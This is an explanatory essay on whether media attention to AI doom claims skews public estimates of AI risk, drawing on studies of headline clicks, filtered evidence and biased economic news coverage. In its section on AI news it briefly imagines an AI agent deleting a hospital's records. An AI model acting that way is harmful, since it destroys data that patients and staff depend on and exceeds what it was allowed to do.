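# Does Uneven Attention to AI Doom Claims Distort Estimates of AI Risk?

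## What does it mean for attention to distort a risk estimate?

Public discussion of artificial intelligence (AI) includes many warnings that AI could kill everyone, permanently take control of the future from humans, or wreck the economy. Here, a *doom claim* is any public claim that AI will or may cause a catastrophe. If doom claims draw more notice than hopeful claims that are just as likely to be true, people who base their risk estimates on the claims that reach them could overestimate the risk. Their estimates could also be roughly right, or even too low, because people have other reasons to dismiss a danger that has never happened.

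In February 2026, Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a piece of fiction about an AI-driven economic slump, and commentators blamed it when share prices fell the next day. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this might be the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. In The Star's *Time to deflate the artificial intelligence doom bubble* (2026), the Reuters columnist Jamie McGeever compared Citrini's post with a hopeful piece published the same day, "The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom". Citrini's post had nearly 10 million views, while the hopeful one had 1.1 million and "little discernible market reaction". McGeever guessed that gloomy scenarios touch the deepest fears of analysts, managers and lawyers whose own jobs are at stake. That may be right, but two posts by different authors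 prove very little, because Citrini may simply have had more followers or a better story.

### From attention to error

For uneven attention to make an estimate of AI risk wrong, four things have to hold together:

1. Bad claims about AI get more attention than good claims of equal size and likelihood.
2. Audiences fail to allow for that selection.
3. The probabilities that people hold or state shift as a result.
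4. The shift takes those probabilities away from the best estimate that the evidence supports.

If any of these fails, the attention has not distorted the estimate, though it may still do harm, such as by making people miserable.

Asymmetric attention is hard to establish because it requires comparing good and bad news of equal size and likelihood. A newspaper that covers every plane crash and no safe landings isn't obviously treating bad news unfairly, since a crash is a far bigger event than a landing. When an asymmetry is real, a common explanation is *negativity bias*, people's tendency to give negative information more weight than equally strong positive information.

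After such a selection, audiences receive *filtered evidence*, which is evidence that has passed through a process favouring some kinds of items over others. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, gave the example of someone who flips a possibly biased coin ten times and then reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker picked those three flips at random, the report is evidence that the coin is biased towards heads. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the same report means that the other seven flips were tails. Yudkowsky also warned against using this as an excuse to throw out every unwelcome argument. A sound reason to worry about AI is still sound if an editor chose to publish it for its headline.

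Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, ran a laboratory experiment in Bonn to test whether people make this correction. A computer drew six numbers from the set 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned money for estimating the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed the remaining numbers that were on the same side of 100 as the guess. If there were fewer than three, it added others to make three, and it hid the rest. Participants knew the rule and had to pass a quiz on it.

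In one round, a participant would typically see 130, then 130, 150 and 70, which average 120. Two more numbers stayed hidden, but under the rule both were low, averaging 70, so the correct answer was about 103. A control group had the same information, except that a 70 appeared on the screen in place of each hidden number. Its median answer was 103. The group that had to remember the hidden numbers unprompted gave a median of 110. Over all rounds, that group's answers were on average about halfway between the correct figure and the average of the visible numbers, though around 60% of participants either corrected fully or ignored the hidden numbers altogether. Feedback on earlier rounds didn't help. A simple on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers cut the error by about half, which suggests that for many people they had not come to mind.

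This is good evidence that many people neglect what a filter has removed. It is weaker evidence about doom claims, because the filter in the experiment depended on participants' own first guesses and didn't select for bad news. Unlike Enke's participants, newspaper readers don't know the exact selection rule, which makes it harder to correct for precisely. But most of them have heard that bad news sells, which may help them correct for it roughly.

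A related mechanism is the *availability heuristic*, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Human extinction has no past examples, so what comes to mind easily must be a story, a film or somebody's scenario. How easily people recall it then reflects how often others have told it.

Paying attention to claims about AI doom doesn't necessarily change anyone's estimate of the risk. A person can read everything published about AI extinction, out of fascination or dread, and still put the chance at 1%, as they did before. Counting clicks and shares is therefore no substitute for asking people what probability they assign.

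Uneven attention can also move an estimate closer to what the evidence supports. Suppose someone has always put the chance of AI extinction this century at one in ten thousand, without much thought, and after a month of alarming articles says 2%. If a careful reading of the evidence supports 3%, the one-sided articles have improved the estimate. McGeever interpreted share prices in a similar way in The Star, writing that either the fear was excessive or the earlier optimism was overdone, and "probably a bit of both". It is also unclear exactly what estimate the evidence supports. Thompson (2026), in *Nobody Knows Anything*, argued that official data on AI's economic effects is so poor that even otherwise analytical people have turned to storytelling. Where the evidence supports a wide range of estimates, only a large shift can count as a clear error.

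### Extinction, loss of control and economic collapse

Much confusion comes from treating doom claims as if they were all about the same thing. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) documents this on both sides of the debate. The AI executive Aidan Gomez, criticising the focus on such risks, used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who takes the risks seriously, did much the same with "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential".

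Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the outcomes more carefully. Extinction means that every human has died. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and has no realistic way of regaining it. This could happen gradually, without any disaster, and people might remain prosperous throughout. In an irreversible civilizational collapse, humans may survive but can never restore a viable civilization. A financial collapse is much less severe than any of these. Humans live across the world in very different circumstances, so anyone arguing that AI could cause extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption does not explain this.

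The Citrini memo falls well short of all three. According to Lichtenberg (2026) in Fortune, it described a scenario with the S&P 500 down 38% and US unemployment at 10.2% in June 2028. That would be a terrible recession, but economies recover from recessions. An investor could have believed the whole memo and still put the chance of extinction at zero. So anything the episode shows about how investors treat frightening economic stories applies only partly to beliefs about extinction.

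The same problem affects *p(doom)*, the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), "doom" generally covers extinction, permanent disempowerment or civilizational collapse, but the exact mix varies and there is no standard method for calculating the number. A researcher who gives 2% to extinction by 2100 and a further 10% to a future in which humans survive but permanently lose control could honestly report a p(doom) of 2% or 12%. If a journalist compares that 12% with someone else's 2%, readers will see a sixfold disagreement where there may be none. The time period also matters, since the chance of extinction by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2040.

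### Why a sensible person attends more to threats

How much attention a danger deserves depends on how bad it would be as well as how likely it is, so giving more attention to claims of bad outcomes does not necessarily show bias.

Let *p* be the probability of a danger, *L* the loss if it arrives and nobody has acted, and *C* the loss from acting. The average loss is *pL* without action and *C* with it, assuming that acting gives full protection. Acting is therefore worthwhile whenever *pL* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*L*. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses this rule to explain why the body's defences, such as anxiety, pain and cough, are so often triggered needlessly. If running from a noise uses 100 calories and failing to run from a lion means a loss of 10,000, running is worthwhile whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. For noises just above that threshold, about 99 in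 every 100 flights will be false alarms, even though the animal is right to run each time.

A household smoke detector works the same way. Suppose leaving the house costs a family $50 in inconvenience and an undetected fire would cost $100,000. The threshold for leaving is then a one in 2,000 chance of fire. If one alarm in 200 comes from a real fire, then over 200 alarms the family spends $10,000 on leaving and avoids a $100,000 loss. The benefits are ten times the costs even though 99.5% of the alarms are false.

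But the probability of fire after a ring is half a percent, no matter how loud the ring is. If the manufacturer made the detector more sensitive to toast, the family would hear more rings for the same number of fires, so each ring would be less likely to mean a fire. The family can reasonably walk outside when it rings, but they would be wrong to think the house is probably burning.

Real figures are close to these invented ones. London Fire Brigade's *Automatic fire alarms* reports 47,500 calls from such alarms in 2025, or 34% of all incidents crews attended. Fewer than 1% of the calls from non-residential buildings turn out to be fires. The brigade therefore doesn't respond to automatic alarms between 7am and 8.30pm unless somebody calls to confirm a fire. It makes exceptions for homes, hospitals, care homes, schools and sites that store large amounts of dangerous substances. These exceptions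 fit the alarm rule well because a missed fire in those places could do far more harm, though the brigade does not give that reason. Asking for a confirming call is also an easy alternative to ignoring alarms or responding to all of them. As Nesse notes, better information lets a system reduce false alarms without becoming less safe.

*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) distinguishes errors of belief from errors of choice. Its example is a bet with a 1% chance of winning $10,000 and a 99% chance of losing one dollar. Someone who knows these odds and takes the bet will nearly always lose a dollar, but their beliefs are accurate and their decision is excellent, because the bet is worth about $99 on average. In the paper's model, even a small inequality in the costs of errors changed people's choices a great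 deal, while a built-in bias towards seeing danger sent beliefs in the wrong direction only if it was strong. The paper's experiment included a prime meant to trigger one such bias, the tendency to see purposeful agents where there are none, but the prime had no detectable effect on choices.

So cautious behaviour is poor evidence that someone overestimates a risk. Reading an article about extinction takes ten minutes, and a well-calibrated person might think that worthwhile even if they considered extinction very unlikely. The model's reassuring result, that beliefs recover from a moderate bias, applies less well to AI. Beliefs recover in the model because each new person gets a fresh private signal about the truth, and fresh signals about whether AI will cause extinction are scarce.

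The alarm rule is a limited defence of doom claims. It takes *p* as an input, so a person whose *p* is inflated can follow it correctly and still take the wrong action. When *L* is the end of humanity, the threshold is so tiny that almost any estimate of *p*, even a made-up one, exceeds it. The rule also assumes that acting works. If acting averts only a fraction *f* of the loss, the threshold rises to *C*/(*fL*), and nobody knows *f* for most proposals to prevent an AI catastrophe. The rule applies to gains as well as threats. The bet in the example is a long shot at a gain, and missing a huge benefit from AI would also be a serious error. Attending more to the threat makes sense when its loss is larger or harder to reverse than the loss of the benefit. This plainly holds for extinction but is much less clear for a recession compared with a boom.

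### Why nobody can keep score

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Things given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. This is easy to check for a weather forecaster. Out of 300 days with a forecast 10% chance of rain, about 30 should be wet, and if 90 were, the forecasts were far too low.

Extinction from AI by 2100 is a single event, and nobody would be alive to score the forecasts if it happened. Survival would provide only weak evidence about which forecast was better. A forecaster who said 1% gave survival a 99% chance, and one who said 20% gave it 80%, so survival would favour the first forecaster by a ratio of only about 1.24 to 1. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the same problem in law, where the definition of risk requires a probability but some events are too rare or too far in the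 future for anyone to measure one.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a good forecasting record on other questions is not a reason to trust someone's estimate of AI extinction risk. AI extinction resembles nothing that forecasters have been scored on, overestimates of rare events barely affect scores, and the wait for results is too long. To illustrate the second point, they imagine one forecaster who reports the true probability of everything and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. If true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, each would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts for us to be 95% sure that the first would score better under the logarithmic score, a standard measure that penalizes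 confident mistakes heavily. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, each would have to make about a trillion.

Those figures depend heavily on the set-up. The two forecasters answer different questions, nearly all about events that are not rare, so luck on those questions hides the difference between the forecasters. The problem shrinks if both forecast the same 300 one-in-a-million events. If 1% were the right figure, there would be only about a one in twenty chance that none of the 300 occurred. Overestimation of rare events is therefore detectable, given enough rare events to ask about. The objection about resemblance remains, because a forecaster who does well on dam failures and volcanic eruptions may have no special insight into AI.

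Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates upward. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster will rationally report the high end of the plausible range. This seems slightly wrong to me.

A forecaster maximises their expected score by reporting the average of the range, so the high end is too high. But the average can be close to the high end. A forecaster who thinks 1% and one in a million are equally likely to be right should report about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure and 5,000 times the lower one. That would seem alarmist to anyone who holds the lower view, but it follows correctly from the forecaster's uncertainty.

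Without a score, estimates that are too low are as likely to go uncorrected as estimates that are too high. Someone who says 0.1% when the evidence supports 5% will probably never face a correction. Claims of economic collapse are easier to check because they can include dates and quantities. In June 2028, anyone will be able to compare the unemployment rate with Citrini's scenario, although Citrini attached no probability to it.

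For extinction and loss of control, the evidence of miscalibration has to be indirect. Researchers can test each step between attention and belief, compare people who have heard different mixtures of claims, or score forecasters on questions about AI that will be resolved sooner. They can also look for contradictions in a person's estimates, which are mistakes regardless of what happens with AI. For example, a person who gives 5% to extinction by 2100 and 3% to "extinction or permanent loss of control" by the same date has made a mistake, because the second possibility includes the first.

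## Does bad news get more attention than good news?

Bad news gets more attention than good news in many settings, but the effect is usually small, and in some large datasets it disappears or reverses. Journalists choose which events to report, and readers then choose which headlines to click on and share. Nearly all of the research concerns ordinary news, so it can suggest how likely an asymmetry is for AI but can't establish that there is one.

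### Which headlines people click on

Much of the experimental evidence on readers comes from Upworthy, a US website that became popular in the early 2010s through clickbait headlines. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, the site showed each visitor one at random, and staff compared the clicks. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 22,743 of these trials from January 2013 to April 2015, with about 105,000 headline variants and more than 370 million views. Many trials tested only pictures, leaving 12,448 that compared different headlines.

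Robertson and colleagues used standard word lists to count the negative words (such as "wrong", "bad" and "awful") and positive words in each headline. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each extra positive word lowered it by 1.0%.

Trials like these separate the effect of a headline's wording from the effect of the story. If an article about a murder gets more clicks than one about a flower show, people may be responding to grim language or may care more about murders. In each Upworthy trial, all the headlines led to the same article. One story, about the end of California's ban on same-sex marriage, ran under a headline about the Supreme Court making millions of people "Very, Very Happy" and under another about how embarrassing the ban would look in ten years. Upworthy randomly chose which headline each visitor saw,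 so differences in the story or the audience can't explain the difference in clicks.

Other differences in wording could still explain the difference in clicks. Editors wrote each headline separately rather than adding a negative word to an existing one, so the headlines also differed in how much they revealed about the story and how curious they made people. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and complexity, but not for every such difference. The trials also didn't test gloomy claims against hopeful ones, because they compared headlines for the same story, and "AI will kill everyone" and "AI will cure cancer" are different stories.

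The effect is small. At the average click rate of 1.39%, one more negative word raises clicks from about 139 to 142 per 10,000 views. The average headline in the trials received only about 52 clicks, and chance alone would typically move that number by about seven in either direction. An editor therefore could not have noticed the effect from a single trial, but editors who ran thousands of trials might have learned to use negative words.

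For doom claims, the results for particular emotions matter more than the overall result for negative words. Robertson and colleagues had predicted that words expressing anger, fear and sadness would all attract clicks. Sad words did, but a headline with a one-standard-deviation higher share of fear words had 0.7% lower odds of a click, and the result for anger was inconclusive. The study is the most famous evidence that negative news attracts clicks, yet it suggests that frightening headlines don't, at least on Upworthy. The fear result deserves limited weight because the word-list scores for fear agreed only loosely with human judgments of the same headlines (a correlation of 0.29). Robertson and colleagues also point out that people click in private but share in public, so fear might increase sharing more than clicks.

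The main result has survived two checks. Matias (2024), who helped publish the Upworthy archive, reported that a caching fault had probably spoiled the randomisation in 22% of its trials, between June 2013 and January 2014. Robertson and colleagues repeated their analysis without those trials and got nearly identical results. Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reproduced the original numbers, then used two large language models to classify each headline by meaning instead of counting positive and negative words. Negative headlines still drew more clicks, but positive headlines no longer drew fewer. This may be because the second most common "positive" word in the original analysis was "pretty", which often means "fairly".

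The effect of negative language on clicks also depends heavily on its target. In *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, which used 43,932 Upworthy headlines, negative language about groups that readers don't belong to raised clicks by 14.1%, compared with 1.6% for negative language about their own groups. Extinction would happen to everyone, so a plain extinction claim doesn't single out an outside group, though a headline could do so by blaming a rival country or a hated company for the danger.

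All of these results predate the current wave of AI and come from one publisher, which described itself as a source of positive news. They also measure what readers clicked on rather than what they believed.

### Other sites, other results

*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, a preprint, covers far more publishers. Across more than 150,000 randomised headline tests on 398 news platforms, negative language had no effect on average. It helped on some platforms and hurt on others, and neither the platforms' content nor their structure explained the difference.

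The preprint's explanation is that people read news for different reasons. In its experiments, some participants imagined looking for trustworthy news and others imagined looking for something fun, and all rated how likely they were to read various headlines. Negative wording made people who wanted credible news suspect manipulation and lose interest, but it could make a headline more appealing to people who wanted entertainment. Because participants only imagined browsing, the explanation is less certain than the field result. But if the explanation is right, alarming headlines about AI could put off the readers who most want to know how large the risk is.

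The newer evidence is a better guide to news sites in general because it covers 398 platforms, while the Upworthy result comes from only one. The Upworthy result probably holds for Upworthy and sites with similar readers.

Evidence from social media is just as mixed. In *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025) used software to classify 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 news organisations in six countries between 2020 and early 2024. They estimate that only about 12.6% were negative. Negative posts received about 15% fewer reactions and 13% fewer comments than other posts, but the number of shares did not differ significantly. By contrast, *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024) found that negative articles were shared more than others, though the strength of the effect varied by site and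 platform.

Unlike a headline trial, neither of these studies holds the story constant. Facebook's ranking system also affects how many people see a post, so a post could get few reactions because few people saw it. Still, Talaga and colleagues show that a strong universal appetite for bad news is unlikely, since one should be visible in six million posts.

### How reporting big events makes the news gloomy

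Readers might receive a lot of bad news even if they had no preference for it. *Big news bias* is the media's tendency to report large changes in either direction, which makes coverage negative when most large changes are bad. *Stock Market Performance in the Media* (Ciccone and Rusche, 2026) measured this bias using the DAX, Germany's main share index, and the country's most-watched nightly news programme, on the public channel ZDF.

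A share index suits this purpose well because everyone can see exactly how much good and bad news there was to report. Research assistants watched 1,846 broadcasts from 2017 to 2024 and found that about 29% gave the day's change in the DAX. Over that period the index rose by 78%, or about 4 points a day. But it fell by an average of 10.5 points on the days when the programme reported the change, and rose by an average of 10 on the other days.

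A viewer who started with the DAX's true level in January 2017 and added up every change the programme reported would have concluded by the end of 2024 that the index had roughly halved. Viewers could rarely correct this impression from the programme itself, which described the index's performance over six months or longer only 12 times in those eight years. ZDF changed the format in 2025 after learning of the findings.

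The obvious explanation is that the editors preferred bad news. Ciccone and Rusche show that much of the gap would have appeared without any such preference. Their argument needs only two facts:

- The programme was more likely to report a large move than a small one, whether the move was up or down.
- Changes in the DAX are negatively skewed, meaning that the index tends to gain in small steps and lose in large ones.

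An invented example shows how these combine. Suppose that over 100 days an index gains 2 points on 90 days, gains 20 points on four days and loses 20 points on six days. It ends up 140 points higher, an average gain of 1.4 points a day. Suppose also that an editor reports only the 20-point moves. The audience hears about four large gains and six large losses, an average loss of 4 points. The editor has treated gains and losses alike, but the news still describes a falling market because it leaves out the 90 small gains that produced the growth.

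Suppose instead that a second editor reports all six losses but only two of the four large gains. The average reported change falls to −10 points, while the average on unreported days is about +2.4. The gap between reported and unreported days is now 12.4 points, compared with 6 points (−4 versus +2) under the even-handed editor. So about half of the second editor's gap comes from favouring big news and the rest from favouring bad news.

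Ciccone and Rusche did essentially the same with the real data. They estimated how the chance of a report depended on the size of the day's move, first letting this relationship differ between rises and falls and then requiring it to be the same for both. They used the second version to simulate what an even-handed programme would have reported. In the simulation, reported days still averaged a loss of about 3 points and unreported days a gain of about 7. This 10-point gap is half the actual 20-point gap. When they measured changes in percent rather than points, the simulated gap was 42% of the actual one.

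Ciccone and Rusche also tested whether skewness was responsible. They used artificial data with the same average, spread and frequency of extreme moves as the DAX, but varied the skewness. The big news bias grew steadily as the skew became more negative. In the real DAX data, the average daily change is positive over all days but becomes negative when only about the largest third of moves are counted. The main share indexes in the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Spain also rose over the period, but each index's average daily change becomes negative when Ciccone and Rusche weight each day by how much the leading online outlets wrote about the index.

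The other half of the gap is their evidence for a true preference for bad news. A fall 10 points larger was 1.5 percentage points more likely to be reported, while a rise 10 points larger was 1.1 points more likely. In the basic analysis, that difference is significant only at the 10% level, so the preference for big news is much better established than the one for bad news.

The reported losses were real and correctly stated, so a viewer who discounts them as exaggerated is correcting for the wrong bias. The viewer needs to account for the days that nobody mentioned. Enke's experiment in Bonn suggests that many people would fail to do this, because many participants neglected hidden numbers even when they knew the rule for hiding them.

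### When bad economic news matters more

Research on other economic news is mixed on whether journalists prefer bad news. Ciccone and Rusche review several of the studies. Harrington (1989) found that US television gave more time to negative economic changes than to positive ones in years without an election. Garz (2014) found that German newspapers ran equal numbers of negative and positive reports in response to bad and good changes in unemployment. Heinz and Swinnen (2015) found that a German newspaper published more than ten times as many articles about firms cutting jobs as about firms adding them. Firms often cut hundreds of jobs in one announcement but hire people a few at a time, so big news bias could explain some of that difference.

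In *Bad News, Good News*, Gambetti, Maffei-Faccioli and Zoi (2023) examined how three major US newspapers covered unemployment. The newspapers responded more strongly to bad changes than to good ones, but bad changes also had larger effects on unemployment itself. When the researchers accounted for this, they found no significant negativity bias. According to Ciccone and Rusche, the 2024 version of the paper reaches the same result by controlling for the size and persistence of the shocks. In a blog post for Norges Bank, Norway's central bank, the researchers give the intuition that newspapers emphasise rising unemployment because it usually gets worse.

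Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rise in unemployment of 0.2 percentage points typically grows to 0.5 points within a year, while a fall of 0.2 points stays at 0.2. A newspaper that gave each change space in proportion to its eventual effect would write two and a half times as much about the rise. A researcher who compared only the monthly figures would call that bias. Readers would also be right to react more strongly to the bad news. Gambetti and colleagues found that bad news changed people's expectations more than good news did, and that only bad news affected consumption.

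This explanation works less well for the DAX, because a fall in share prices today is a very poor guide to which way they will move tomorrow. It may not fully explain the unemployment coverage either. Soroka and Wlezien (2026), in *Negativity and Misinformation*, compared more than 20 years of coverage on six US television broadcasters with the official unemployment figures and found that inaccurate coverage was associated with giving too much weight to negative information. A newspaper that was only looking ahead would have no reason to be less accurate. Both findings could be right, since one concerns newspapers and the other television.

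Whether bad or good news gets the stronger reaction can depend on the medium. *Negativity and Positivity Biases in Economic News Coverage* compared the tone of newspapers and Twitter after changes in US unemployment from 2008 to 2014. The tone of newspapers shifted more when unemployment rose, while the tone of Twitter shifted more when it fell.

### Does AI news follow the same pattern?

Ciccone and Rusche suggest that big news bias may arise wherever steady progress alternates with occasional large setbacks, but leave the testing to others. Parts of AI fit this description well. If an AI tool saves a programmer an hour, no newspaper will report it, even if the same thing happens to a million programmers that day. If an AI agent deletes a hospital's records, every newspaper can cover it as a single event with a date, a place and a victim.

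But good news about AI is often sudden too. A new model can do something that no earlier model could, or solve a problem that people had failed to solve for decades. Companies also save up months of small improvements and announce them together at a launch. In the earlier example, the 90 small gains were worth 180 points in total. If a company bundled them into nine gains of 20 points, the index would rise by the same amount. But the even-handed editor, following the same rule as before, would now report 13 large gains and six large losses, an average gain of about 7.4 points, which would make the news too cheerful instead of too gloomy.

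Harms from AI, including loss of human control, can also be gradual. A firm could stop hiring junior staff without announcing a layoff. Journalists who look for big events would tend to miss such changes, as they miss small gains in the DAX. For these harms, big news bias would make the public worry too little.

AI news is also harder to sort into good and bad than rises and falls in the DAX. A model that is much better at finding software flaws helps people who repair their software, but it is bad news for people whose software nobody repairs. Whether an article about that model counts as positive or negative therefore depends on who classifies it.

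The share-price and unemployment studies are most relevant to claims of economic collapse. If fears about AI cause share prices to plunge, the plunge will get more coverage than the many days of small gains, however investors interpret that coverage. If AI raises unemployment and that rise tends to cause further increases, heavy coverage may be justified.

Unlike the DAX, extinction risk has no daily figure, so reporters can only cover what people say about it. Journalists who like big news would probably favour the most extreme predictions, whether of extinction or of an end to disease and poverty, over a researcher's estimate that the risk is 3%. Whether this makes the coverage too gloomy depends on how many extreme predictions of each kind there are, which the DAX study does not cover.

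Testing whether bad news about AI gets more attention would require a list of AI events or claims, with an independent measure of how large each one was, to compare with media coverage. Without such a list, even a precise count of gloomy and hopeful articles can't show whether journalists favoured bad news or had more of it to report.

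## Is news about AI mostly about doom?

Through at least the middle of 2026, most news about AI was neutral or positive, and only a small share mentioned existential risk. But people don't read a random sample of what journalists publish, and one frightening post can reach more people than thousands of articles about office software.

### The tone of the coverage

CARMA, a media monitoring company, has counted positive and negative articles about AI in more countries than most researchers have. It classified 57% of 12,000 articles from 2025, drawn from 500 outlets in 37 markets, as positive, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. Sanchis (2026), in *Perceptions of AI*, gives CARMA's results for the first half of 2026, based on 6,006 articles in 45 markets. The positive share had fallen to 47%, and the negative share had risen from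 13% to 28%. The ratio of positive to negative articles therefore fell from more than four to one to less than two to one.

Some of that change may come from the different mix of markets. In addition, CARMA writes for communications professionals, who have more reason to pay for monitoring when AI's reputation is changing quickly. Still, a rise of 15 percentage points is large, and Sanchis gives plausible reasons for it. The US-Iran conflict drew attention to military AI, and journalists wrote about cybercrime, misinformation, lawsuits and job losses.

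Loss of human oversight was the leading AI risk in CARMA's 2025 sample, but in early 2026 cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance overtook it. None of those four topics is extinction. So the news became gloomier while the risk closest to a doom claim became relatively less prominent. Even loss of human oversight is only a loose match, since it could describe a bank that lets software reject loans without a human check.

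Researchers using other methods have also found more positive coverage than negative. Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), in *Covering AI in Danish business*, read 1,189 Danish articles from 2025 and kept the 498 that linked AI to a Danish company. Judging by headline and subheading, they coded 47% as positive, 32% as neutral and 21% as negative. Human coders avoid some of the mistakes that software makes, but this choice of topic excludes most doom claims, because an article about human extinction will rarely mention a Danish company.

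*The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers AI news more generally. In its sentiment analysis of 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, about 18.3% were positive and 5.1% negative, leaving roughly three-quarters neutral. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) used a language model to score 22,230 articles published between 2006 and July 2024 by ten technology outlets, including Wired and The Verge. Their tone was generally positive, although both positive and negative language have increased since 2022.

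High-profile US newspapers are less cheerful. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three of them, found a cautious tone. But these newspapers emphasised everyday uses and current effects of AI over speculative futures, so their caution was not mainly about the end of humanity.

All of these figures measure tone, which is a poor guide to how often readers encounter a doom claim. For example, the invented headline "Survey puts average estimate of extinction risk at 5%" makes a doom claim in neutral language, while "AI tutor disappoints parents" is negative but unrelated to doom. Averaging can also hide a doom claim in a long article. The model used in *A Longitudinal Analysis* can't process a long article all at once, so the researchers split each article into pieces, scored the pieces and averaged the scores. Suppose five pieces describe a successful product launch and each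 gets a 70% probability of being positive, while a sixth quotes the company's founder on human extinction and gets 5%. The average is 59%, so the article still looks positive.

### How much of the coverage concerns extinction

Counting the risks themselves avoids this problem. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, summarise the negative effects of AI reported in each article and sort the summaries into categories.

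GPT-4o found negative effects in 16,312 articles. About half of these mentioned societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation, and a third mentioned legal risks, such as violations of privacy. Only 7.2% (about 1,180 articles, or less than 3% of the full sample) mentioned existential risks. The category included loss of control over AI leading to war and AI acting against human interests, so the share that mentioned extinction must have been smaller. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%).

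GPT-4o made many mistakes sorting the articles. The researchers checked it against their own coding of 1,060 summaries and kept only the categories where it had caught at least 70% of the cases. Even so, errors of this size can't make a small share large. If GPT-4o missed 30% of the articles about existential risk and never wrongly included one, the true share would be about 10% of the articles reporting harms. A bigger concern is that the researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had selected, partly because of paywalls, so newspapers that charge their readers are probably under-represented.

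Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, report a figure that looks much higher. This time they used 31,252 articles from six countries over the same period, and a standard list of seven risk categories, none specifically for existential risk. Among US articles that reported harms, 20% mentioned "AI system safety, failures, & limitations", a category that includes both extinction and chatbots whose safety rules are easy to break. Left-leaning US outlets tended to write about everyday failures like the chatbot example, and right-leaning outlets about dangerous capabilities that could cause mass harm or extinction.

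The 20% is therefore best treated as a rough upper limit on the share about extinction or loss of control. It is compatible with the 7.2% from the 27 countries, but this agreement adds little confidence because both samples came from the same news database.

Coverage of extinction risk can be one-sided even if there is little of it. An article about AI saving accountants time is no evidence against extinction, so a thousand such articles don't balance one that predicts it. The counterpart of a doom claim is an argument that the catastrophe won't happen, which is hardly a news story. If 3% of AI articles contained a warning of extinction and 0.5% contained a rebuttal, readers would encounter six warnings for every rebuttal, even if AI news was positive overall. The counts of tone and risk categories don't measure this ratio.

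### Why company sources make the news more positive

AI companies supply much of the material for AI news. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reviews the research on this. In a British study from 2018, nearly 60% of articles were about an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia. Researchers in Canada found that journalists covered AI more as business news than as science and included very few critical voices. A review of 30 studies from various countries found largely positive evaluations of AI.

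Most of that research predates ChatGPT, but much of the commentary still comes from companies. In Sanchis's breakdown of leading commentators for early 2026, chief executives and other senior executives account for 55%, academics for 14%, and campaign groups and think tanks for 3%.

A company launching a product gives reporters a date, a demonstration and an executive to interview, so the story is easy to write. An academic who doubts the product may need months to test it, and by then the launch is no longer news. The executive also has an interest in describing the product favorably.

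The tone of the articles fits this explanation. *Disappointment or hype?* found that coverage was more positive when the only people discussing a tool were its developers or vendors, and articles quoting chief executives were the most positive in CARMA's sample. But the sources may not have caused the tone, because reporters may rely on the company alone when the story is a routine launch with little bad to report, and seek out critics when something has gone wrong.

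Company sources don't always make the news positive, either. About 11% of CARMA's articles featuring chief executives also discussed layoffs, and 52% of those were negative. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has warned of catastrophic risks from AI and has become one of the most prominent voices in the coverage. Anthropic's share of the attention given to AI companies rose from 4% in 2025 to 17% in early 2026. Sanchis attributes this rise to the company's clashes with the US government, so it isn't a sign that catastrophe itself attracts reporters. But it does mean a journalist who relies on industry sources can now get a doom claim from them.

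### Is there an "AI panic"?

Some critics think the media give doom claims far too much credibility. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) accuses a documentary of treating opposing views as equally valid when the evidence overwhelmingly supports one of them. She complains, for example, that the film puts Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, next to Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom she describes as an author of Harry Potter fan fiction.

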